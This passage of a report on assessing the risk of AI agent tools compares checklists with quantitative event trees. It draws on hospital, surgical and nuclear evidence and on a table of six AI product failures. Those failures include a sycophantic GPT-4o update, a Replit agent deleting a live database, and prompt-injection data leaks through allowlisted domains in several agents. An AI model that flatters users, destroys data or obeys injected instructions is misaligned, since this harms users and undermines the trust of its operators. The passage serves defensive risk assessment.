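
Applying rules takes much less work than quantitative assessment. The ransomware scenario had ten factors and five benchmark tasks, so each expert made 50 estimates in each of two rounds. Nine experts made about 900 estimates in total, and the process took weeks or months. A simple tree for the mail assistant might take an afternoon, but testing its most important inputs could take much longer. An organisation that adds several tools a week can't do a quantitative assessment for each one.

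Rules also produce more consistent results, provided people agree on the answers. If two analysts differ by a factor of three on each of the tree's first three inputs, their results can differ by a factor of 27. But a tree makes the disagreement easier to resolve, because the analysts can see which input they disagree about and look for evidence on it. If one person rates a hazard 3 and another rates it 4, they may not know whether they disagree about the hazard or the scale.

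Numbers are much better for comparing options. The table starts from the event tree's figure of 0.1 harmful drafts a year and shows how many would remain with different controls. The figure for a fixed list of recipients is invented, and the others come from Anthropic's test of dangerous commands.

| Control | Harmful drafts it stops | Harmful sends a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.1 |
| Employee approves each message | 13.6% | 0.086 |
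| Employee approves each message, after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | 0.095 |
| Classifier reviews each message | 89% | 0.011 |
| Assistant can write only to a fixed list | 95% | 0.005 |

Meta's Rule of Two permits an agent with all three dangerous properties as long as there is human approval. In this example, human approval removes less than a seventh of the risk, but on a form with a box for "human approval" it would count the same as a control that removes nearly all the risk. The figures could change considerably without changing the ranking of the options.

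A quantitative assessment can also compare a change with the situation before it, as SaferAI's models do. If employees already send confidential files to the wrong people three times a year and the assistant would halve that number, the 0.09 harmful sends it adds may be worth accepting. Most rule-based forms have no place to record a reduction in an existing risk.

Frequencies can be added across agents to show their combined risk. Twelve agents with the same risk as the mail assistant would together produce about one harmful send a year. A scoring scheme might correctly rate each of them as low risk and approve them all, without anyone deciding whether the organisation accepts one leak a year. The sum gives the right average even when the events are related, but related events make bad years worse. If all twelve agents use the same model, one new attack could work on all of them.

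Neither approach accounts for hazards that nobody has listed. The event tree above covers only attacks, and its precise-looking result could distract people from other hazards. Suppose the assistant sends 20,000 messages a year, one in 5,000 goes to the wrong person, and one in 20 of those contains something confidential. That adds 0.2 leaks a year, more than twice as many as attacks cause. A checklist with a row for misdirected mail would have revealed the omission, so it is useful to look for scenarios in a rule-based register before estimating anything. Wisakanto and colleagues try to reduce the problem by examining a system's features systematically, but they accept that their method can't completely address unknown hazards.

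### The case against numbers

One objection to a figure like 0.0864 is false precision. Nobody knows the mail assistant's risk that exactly, and a manager may trust the number more than a rating of "medium". Assessors usually reply by reporting a range, but a range from 0.003 to 2.3 can seem too wide to be useful.

An analyst can still use a wide range to make a decision by working out the value at which the decision would change. Suppose the fixed list of recipients would cost $2,000 a year and stop 95% of the harmful sends that get past the employee, at an average loss of $109,000 each. The list pays for itself if more than about 0.02 harmful sends a year, or one every 50 years, would otherwise get past the employee. The organisation only has to judge whether the true rate is above or below that threshold. With the ranges used earlier, there is about a three-in-four chance that it is above,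 and the average rate is far above it.

The lack of data is a more serious problem. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers reveal little about their failed attempts, and victims often keep quiet about successful ones. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study from the same line of research, responds to this problem by citing the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's successful use of expert estimates for power plant risks. This is good evidence that structured expert judgement can be useful, but nuclear engineers can base their estimates on well-understood components with known failure rates. An AI agent has few such components, and the next version of its model may behave differently.

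Organisations that avoid making an uncertain estimate often rely on an unstated one. An organisation that approves the send tool because an attack seems unlikely has still estimated a probability. If it writes down its assumption that 1 in 10,000 messages is hostile, a colleague in the security team can at least correct it.

The objection about adaptive opponents is the hardest to answer. In September 2025, The Economist argued that people who build on language models should think like Victorian engineers, who built in extra strength because they couldn't be sure of their iron. Willison mostly agreed, but made an exception for security, where in his words "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the 1% that works. Unlike iron, attackers can also tell each other about the weaknesses they find. Even if each attempt independently has only a 1% chance of success, an attacker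 who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes 300 has a 95% chance.

An analyst can avoid relying on any probability that an attacker controls. For the mail assistant, this means setting the success rate to 100%. With ten hostile messages a year, employee approval alone would then leave 8.6 harmful sends, which would be unacceptable. The fixed list, which no email can alter, would leave 0.5 even if the employee approved everything. The example doesn't assume that the list stops every harmful send, because an attacker could still take over an account on it. This calculation is a stress test rather than an upper bound, because the number of hostile messages could also rise once attackers learn that an attack works.

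Willison's objection therefore applies mainly to using a low attack success rate to justify omitting a control. It applies much less to estimates of accidents, such as misdirected emails, because accidents don't adapt to the organisation's defences. It also doesn't rule out using numbers to compare controls under the assumption that an attack gets through.

### Rules for most changes, numbers for the difficult ones

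Older industries already combine the two approaches. In aviation, as Wisakanto and colleagues describe, analysts use failure probabilities to assign a system to an assurance level, which determines the safety measures. The strictest requirements include a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers applying the measures can work from fixed requirements instead of repeating the analysis for every part.

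An organisation could do something similar with its AI tools. A central team would estimate the risk of a few common designs, such as an agent that reads outside mail and can write to anyone, and turn the results into standard requirements. Developers would follow these without calculating the risk themselves. The team would recalculate when a new attack appeared or the organisation changed models, and the new requirements would apply to every system of the affected design.

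Rules can also decide which changes need a calculation. Most additions, such as a tool that looks up public holidays, would pass a short checklist. A change would go to a quantitative assessment in a few cases:

- it gives an agent a forbidden combination of capabilities, and the team wants an exception;
- moving one rating up or down by a level would change the decision;
- the worst plausible loss is large, however unlikely it seems;
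- the team has to choose between controls with very different costs.

The mail assistant meets the first and third conditions, and probably the fourth. By default, the rules would let it write only to a fixed list of recipients. A team that wanted to let it write to any address would have to submit an event tree with ranges, including one version in which every hostile message succeeds. Some rules should apply regardless of the calculation. For example, the organisation might forbid the assistant to send passwords under any circumstances, so that nobody can use an optimistic probability to argue for an exception.

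Once the assistant is running, the organisation should compare the estimates with its records. A full year without a harmful send would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three a year. The earlier steps of the tree happen more often, so they are easier to check. Staff can count the hostile messages that filters find and the drafts that employees refuse, and the team can replace its invented inputs with these counts, although they leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

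## Evidence on whether the procedures catch real hazards

An event tree gives a number that an organisation can later compare with its records. A rule-based assessment also makes a prediction, that the changes it passes will rarely cause harm, but this is harder to check. Four kinds of evidence would help:

- *Hazards found before launch*, especially ones the developers didn't already know about.
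- *Hazards missed*, meaning weaknesses or harms that came to light later and that no assessor had written down.
- *False alarms*, where the procedure stopped a harmless change or added controls it didn't need.
- *Harm compared with a similar group* that didn't use the procedure.

Comparing outcomes with and without a procedure provides the most valuable evidence, because developers would have dealt with some hazards anyway. A count of hazards found is the easiest evidence to collect but the weakest, since workshop participants can list several pages of hazards without preventing any of them.

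There appears to be almost no direct evidence of any of these kinds for AI systems. ARC has had no formal evaluation, and Meta supports its Rule of Two with an argument, not a trial. Studies of permission prompts and tool combinations have measured individual controls and hazards, but not whether a whole procedure makes systems safer. Companies may have better data that they haven't published.

Isolated reports from developers don't supply the missing evidence. One of the IBM developers interviewed by Lee and colleagues worked on an IT agent that the company's cybersecurity team flagged for "trying to find and delete root folder". A second team can evidently catch a serious problem, but it's unclear from this anecdote whether a form, a monitoring system or luck brought the agent to the team's attention, or how many similar problems nobody noticed.

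Hospitals and nuclear plants have used comparable procedures for much longer, and researchers there have tested some of them.

### Two methods applied to one process

If a method finds most of the hazards in a process, a second good method should find mostly the same ones. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, tested this at a London service where pharmacists manage patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of staff, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, analysed the service separately on the same day. Both groups had the same facilitators and used the same diagram of tasks.

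The first group spent two hours on the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which facilitators ask what would happen if each task went wrong. The second group spent six hours on HFMEA, a version of failure mode and effects analysis for health care. This group rated each possible failure for likelihood and severity and placed it on a risk matrix.

| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards on the list | 61 | 72 |
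| The other group also found it | 17 | 16 |
| The other group found part of it | 11 | 14 |
| The other group missed it | 33 | 42 |

(The matches differ slightly between columns because one broad hazard sometimes corresponded to two narrower ones.)

The groups also disagreed about serious hazards. The HFMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 hazards that it thought needed further analysis. The SWIFT group's list partially matched five of these and omitted the other seven. Yet all five members of the SWIFT group said their workshop had identified the most serious hazards in patient care. This is a good reason to discount the high accuracy ratings that users gave ARC's web application in its pilot.

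Potts and colleagues also estimated how many hazards both groups had missed, with a method ecologists use to count fish. An ecologist marks one catch, releases it, and checks what share of a second catch has marks. If a third of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a third of the population. The HFMEA list contained 37% of the SWIFT hazards, counting partial matches as half. If it also contained about 37% of all hazards, the total would be around 195. A standard correction for small samples lowers this to 190, so the two workshops together found fewer than 60% of the estimated total.

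The estimate is rough. Counting partial matches as full ones would reduce it to about 150, and ignoring them would raise it to almost 260. The method also assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find, but both groups will notice the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

Earlier safety work at the same service supports the view that both lists missed a lot. Investigations of past incidents had identified communication with other health services, particularly family doctors, as a key problem, but the lists largely omitted it. The diagram of tasks covered only what the service controlled, although patients were most at risk when they moved between services. Neither group mentioned needle safety, even though the clinics take blood. The HFMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the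 structure of the exercise.

With only one group per method, nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effects of the people and the extra four hours. The people probably matter a good deal. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two teams used the same method on the same process and identified only a few of the same hazards.

Another test is to compare a hazard list with accidents. In 2009, two teams at hospitals in the same English NHS trust listed what could go wrong when staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the teams' lists with 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over the previous three years. The teams had listed the type of failure involved in 13 of them (59%). Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported type of failure.

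With 22 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for that 59% is roughly 36% to 79%. Staff don't report everything, so the incident database is an imperfect standard. But the test was lenient in one respect, because the incidents had already happened and anyone on the teams who had searched the trust's database would have found the omitted doses.

The teams' ratings did no better than their lists. They expected most failures to happen at least once a month, but staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams' frequency estimates also had little relation to how often staff reported each failure.

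More studies of this kind wouldn't necessarily settle whether hazard analysis reduces harm. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) collected 62 published analyses and extracted 579 high-risk failures from those that used failure mode and effects analysis. The review didn't require a comparison group, so it can describe what teams found and recommended but not whether patients were safer. The recommendations tended to add to the department's workload, which is a drawback even when a hazard is real.

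In one of the 62, a Chinese team analysed a form of bone marrow irradiation twice and found 25 high-risk failures the first time and 20 different ones the second. The team defined "high-risk" as the top 20% of its ranking, a cut-off that always produces a list of high risks, however safe the process has become. If the team had dealt with the first 25, others would have moved up to replace them, so the 20 new failures don't necessarily show that the first analysis missed them.

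These percentages should not be applied to AI systems. Two developers using the same register would probably agree more than the London groups did, because they would start from a common list rather than from scratch. But their agreement would be weak evidence of completeness, since both would miss anything the register leaves out.

The kinds of hazard that teams missed are more informative. The London diagram stopped at the edge of the service, much as an inventory of the mail assistant's tools leaves out the program that displays its summaries. An omitted dose is a failure to act, which is easy to overlook when a list is built from the actions a system can take. For example, the mail assistant could leave an urgent message out of its summary, and no capability on the form would obviously lead to that.

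### The surgical safety checklist

Surgery has the best data on whether a checklist reduces harm. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item list that operating teams go through before, during and after an operation. Teams use it to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the procedure, and it is also meant to get them talking to each other.

The first major study of the surgical checklist, in 2009, compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries adopted it. Among 3,733 patients before and 3,955 after, complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8% (González Mariño, 2024, *Safety of surgery*). Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist quickly, but a before-and-after study cannot separate its effect from other improvements over the same period.

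A larger test came from Ontario, where the government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before adoption and the three months after, covering more than 215,000 procedures. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

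The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, so the checklist may well have had a modest benefit, but not the reduction of nearly half seen in the 2009 study.

Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% compliance, but those figures are from 2013, after the periods the study compared. Dr Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote the accompanying editorial, doubted that hospitals were using the list so consistently, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

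Researchers from both studies debated the evidence in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019). Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who had worked on the 2009 study, argued that Ontario had introduced the checklist hastily and that the researchers had measured its effect too soon. They also objected that the Ontario study included many outpatient procedures, such as eye surgery, in which deaths are rare. Scotland introduced the checklist with careful support, and surgical deaths fell by 39% during its programme. There was no similar fall among patients who didn't have operations.

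Ontario's figures weaken these objections. Deaths among inpatients fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, a proportional drop similar to that for all patients, and this change wasn't statistically significant either. Comparing longer periods gave similar results. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 also used a special intervention or educational programme, though these may have amounted to very little.

David Urbach and Justin Dimick, on the other side, attributed the most impressive results to selection. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a safety programme built around the checklist, but there was no effect across the state as a whole. Hospitals that complete such a programme may be ones that would have improved anyway. Haynes and Gawande largely accepted this point, but replied that motivated teams still need a tool.

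A randomised trial should settle such a dispute, but by 2019 there had been only one, in two hospitals. Units adopted the checklist at different times in random order (a stepped-wedge design), and those still waiting served as the comparison. Complications fell, but deaths did not fall significantly. Urbach and Dimick criticised the trial for leaving out patients whose teams hadn't complied with the checklist, because those teams may have differed in other ways.

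Combining the studies doesn't remove their weaknesses. González Mariño examined three meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones), and all three found fewer deaths and complications with the checklist. In two of them the risk of death was 23% lower, and in the third the odds were 25% lower. He rated confidence in all three as "critically low", mainly because of their methods for combining studies and checking for unpublished ones. Most of the underlying studies were observational.

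The checklist probably helps when teams use it seriously, but the effect is probably much smaller than the 2009 figures suggest. Even its critics in the debate recommended keeping it for the sake of teamwork.

A surgical team uses this checklist at every operation, with the patient in the room, whereas a developer completes an AI assessment once per change. Approval of individual messages is a closer equivalent to the checklist. Still, near-perfect compliance figures in Ontario went with little measurable benefit, which is reason to doubt the percentage of completed forms as a measure of an AI procedure.

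The Ontario results also show that rare harm is hard to measure. The median hospital performed 654 procedures in the three months before adoption, which would mean four or five deaths at the average death rate. No single hospital had a significant change in mortality. An organisation that approves a few dozen AI changes a year has even less chance of detecting an effect by counting serious accidents.

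### The San Onofre steam generators

US nuclear regulation has a close equivalent of the trigger rule. Under the federal regulation 10 CFR 50.59, the operator of a nuclear plant can make some changes without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The operator evaluates the change against eight criteria and applies for a licence amendment only if the criteria require one. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), an NRC memorandum, explains that this evaluation determines whether the regulator must review the change, not whether the change is safe. The operator must meet all the other safety requirements either way.

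Southern California Edison relied on this rule to replace the steam generators at two reactors at its San Onofre plant, in January 2010 and January 2011. On 31 January 2012, one of the new generators leaked. The radiation dose to the public was about one two-millionth of the annual limit, but inspectors found significant wear on more than 100 tubes. A design error had made conditions inside the generators harsher than the designers expected, and the tubes were rubbing against each other. Edison retired both reactors in June 2013.

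The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) examined whether replacing San Onofre's steam generators had required a licence amendment and whether a review could have found the flaw. The report criticised the NRC's 2009 inspection and found "no assurance" that the agency had been right to conclude that no amendment was needed, according to The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight*. World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reported that a former NRC regional official told the investigators Edison should have requested an amendment. Utility Dive adds that the official thought a review might have uncovered the flaw.

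NRC staff disagreed about how much this mattered. Dapas and colleagues accepted that oversight of the rule could improve, but called the issues "tangential to the technical cause of the problem". They described the violation as Edison's failure to verify the design, which the company had to do whether or not it submitted the change to the regulator.

Both positions are reasonable. An amendment would have let outside experts examine the generators, but nobody knows whether they would have noticed an error in the designer's computer modelling. The dispute is hard to resolve with data. Lee (2014), in *San Onofre Report Faults Oversight by Regulators*, reported that 53 of 65 plants had replaced their steam generators without prior approval since 1989, while only six replacements had gone through the amendment process. If San Onofre was the only serious failure among the 53, the six reviewed replacements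 would probably have succeeded even if the review achieved nothing.

This case transfers to AI better than the hospital studies do because in both settings the organisation that wants a change decides whether the change needs outside review, and an inspector who checks that decision may also miss the flaw. But a nuclear operator leaves a written evaluation that investigators can reread years later, and it has to verify its designs whether or not they get outside review. An organisation with a trigger rule for AI tools can do the same by keeping a short record of why each exempt change was exempt and requiring basic tests of every change, exempt or not.

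### Six cases from AI products

Another way to test the procedures is to apply them to AI products that later went wrong. The table applies three rules to six such cases: "assess every new tool", ARC's list of capabilities and their associated hazards, and Meta's Rule of Two. "Flags" means that the rule would have required a closer look or a control. The verdicts are based on the wording of the rules, not on what the companies' own reviews did.

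| Case | Relevant capability | Every new tool | ARC | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025: the model flattered its users | Nothing new | Passes | No new entries | Passes |
| Replit, July 2025: a coding agent deleted a live database | Running code and changing data | Flags | Flags deletion of data | Passes if the agent read nothing untrusted |
| Notion 3.0, September 2025: a document could make the agent leak a team's data | Reading private documents and searching the web | Flags | Flags injection through files | Flags if a search query counts as outward communication |
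| Claude Cowork, January 2026: an attacker could obtain a user's files | Reading files and contacting approved internet domains | Flags | Flags exposure of data in files | Passes if the list of domains counts as a barrier |
| Copilot Cowork, May 2026: an attacker could obtain a user's files | Reaching files and emailing the user without approval | Flags | Flags exposure of data in files, but not the emails | Passes if email to the user counts as internal |
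| Claude's web-fetch tool, July 2026: a website could extract personal details | Remembering past chats and opening certain web addresses | Flags | Flags injection through websites | Passes if the limit on addresses counts as a barrier |

The GPT-4o update is the clearest example of a hazard that capability-based rules missed. OpenAI changed the behaviour of a model already available in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. By the company's own account, its standard evaluations and user trials had looked good, but it had no launch test specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update. A rule requiring an assessment of every model change would have applied here, but OpenAI did assess the update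 and still released it.

ARC's success on the Replit case is partly circular, because Khoo and colleagues used a Replit failure to rate data deletion as likely. A register built from known cases will always do well on accidents its authors knew about. The Rule of Two does badly on the Replit case because it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes.

The other four cases are demonstrations by security researchers, which Willison collected on his blog. ARC and the simplest rule would have prompted somebody to look at the product in all four. The Rule of Two comes closest to the actual hazard, but its result depends on whether the assessor decides that the agent can send data out. For three of the four products, a sensible assessor could have decided that it can't.

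Two of those products had a real control. Claude Cowork could contact only certain domains by default, but one of those domains was Anthropic's own service, where an attacker could also have an account. Claude's web-fetch tool could open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, with an exception for links on pages it had already opened. That exception was enough to let information out, and Anthropic has since removed it.

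Willison describes two more cases of the same kind. Salesforce's Agentforce restricted where images could come from, but its list of trusted addresses included an expired domain that researchers could register. Google's coding tool Antigravity limited its browser to a default list of sites, one of which lets anyone collect the data sent to it.

In all of these cases somebody had recognised the general hazard and chosen a suitable type of control. The mistake was in the details, and a form with the entry "outgoing traffic restricted: yes" would not reveal it. For the mail assistant, the equivalent would be a fixed list of recipients that includes a mailing list with outside subscribers, or the address of a former supplier whose domain has lapsed. For each address on the list, the assessor should therefore ask who can read mail sent to it and whether that could change.

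Finding a hazard also doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes it. Anthropic declined to pay a reward for the report on its web-fetch tool because it said it had already identified the weakness internally. Google listed data theft through Antigravity's browser agent as a known issue and said it was working on a fix, but the product was already available. Even if these companies' assessments had found every hazard, users would still have been exposed.

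### Why a sample of failures is a weak test

The verdicts in the table benefit from hindsight. Anyone who knows that data leaked through an image in an email will see the image as an outgoing channel, but an assessor before launch would have had a long list of features and no indication of which one mattered. The conditional verdicts ("passes if") reduce this problem but don't remove it.

The sample also favours the Rule of Two. Four of the six cases come from posts that Willison had tagged "lethal-trifecta", so they involve nearly the same combination of properties that the rule restricts. The rule flags neither of the two cases chosen for other reasons. A sample of accidents caused by agents' own mistakes would be just as biased against the rule, making it look almost useless.

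A more basic problem is that the table contains only products that went wrong. A rule that rejected every change would flag all six. To see what this leaves out, suppose an organisation makes 200 changes a year, ten of which have a serious weakness, and compare two rules:

| | Weak changes flagged (of 10) | Sound changes flagged (of 190) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 9 | 20 | 31% |
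| Rule B | 10 | 150 | 6% |

Rule B catches all ten weak changes and Rule A catches nine, so Rule B is better if you count only failures. But Rule B sends 160 changes to the reviewers, who will find a real problem in about one of every 16 and may stop looking carefully. Rule A leaves them enough time to examine the nine properly. The right choice depends on how bad a miss would be and how many sound changes each rule sends to review.

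Nobody knows this count for the rules in the table of AI products. The Rule of Two probably raises many flags, because the assistants people most want tend to have all three properties.

The hazards that a procedure prevents are missing too. If a developer reads the form, realises the send tool is too broad and narrows it before submitting, the organisation has no incident and possibly no record. Preventing hazards this way is one of the better arguments for rule-based assessments, and the hardest to test, because these successes look the same as changes that were never dangerous.

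The severity of the four demonstrated weaknesses is also uncertain. Researchers showed that data could be extracted, but Willison reports no victims. In September 2025 he told The Economist that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this", though he expected that to change. A weakness that nobody has exploited is still worth fixing, but it counts as a missed hazard, not measured harm.

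For a fairer retrospective test, researchers could use only what was public at launch to write short descriptions of, say, 40 products, half of which later had a serious problem. Assessors who didn't know the outcomes would apply one of the rules to each description. Researchers could then count both misses and false alarms, and having two assessors for each product would show how much the answer depends on the assessor. The assessors would have to be unfamiliar with the famous cases, and such people get harder to find every year.

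### Tests an organisation can run itself

An organisation doesn't have to wait for published research, because it can test its own procedure on its own changes.

The trigger rule is the easiest part of the procedure to test. Each quarter, the organisation picks some exempt changes at random and gives them a full assessment. If 60 such assessments find nothing serious, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of exempt changes have a serious hazard that the assessment can detect. Even one serious finding is useful, because the organisation can ask what trigger question would have caught it.

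The organisation can test the hazard list by repeating the London experiment on a small scale. Suppose a developer assesses the mail assistant with the register and lists 12 hazards, while a security engineer starts from a blank sheet and lists 10. If 6 appear on both lists, the simple version of the fish-counting method gives an estimated total of 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 are probably still missing. These numbers are too small for a precise estimate, but a small overlap is a clear sign that hazards are missing. The engineer shouldn't see the register first, because two people working from the same list will agree closely however incomplete it is.

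The organisation should also compare each finished list with its incident log and support tickets. The antibiotic teams overlooked omitted doses that staff had been reporting for three years, and searching the log would have taken far less time than the analysis.

Measuring whether the procedure reduces harm takes more planning. A large organisation could introduce the procedure department by department in random order, as in the stepped-wedge trial. Serious leaks would be too rare to compare, so the organisation could have outside testers attack a sample of systems from departments with and without the procedure. The testers would not know which systems were which. If they found a serious weakness in 12 of 20 systems without the procedure and 4 of 20 with it, the difference would be unlikely to arise by chance.
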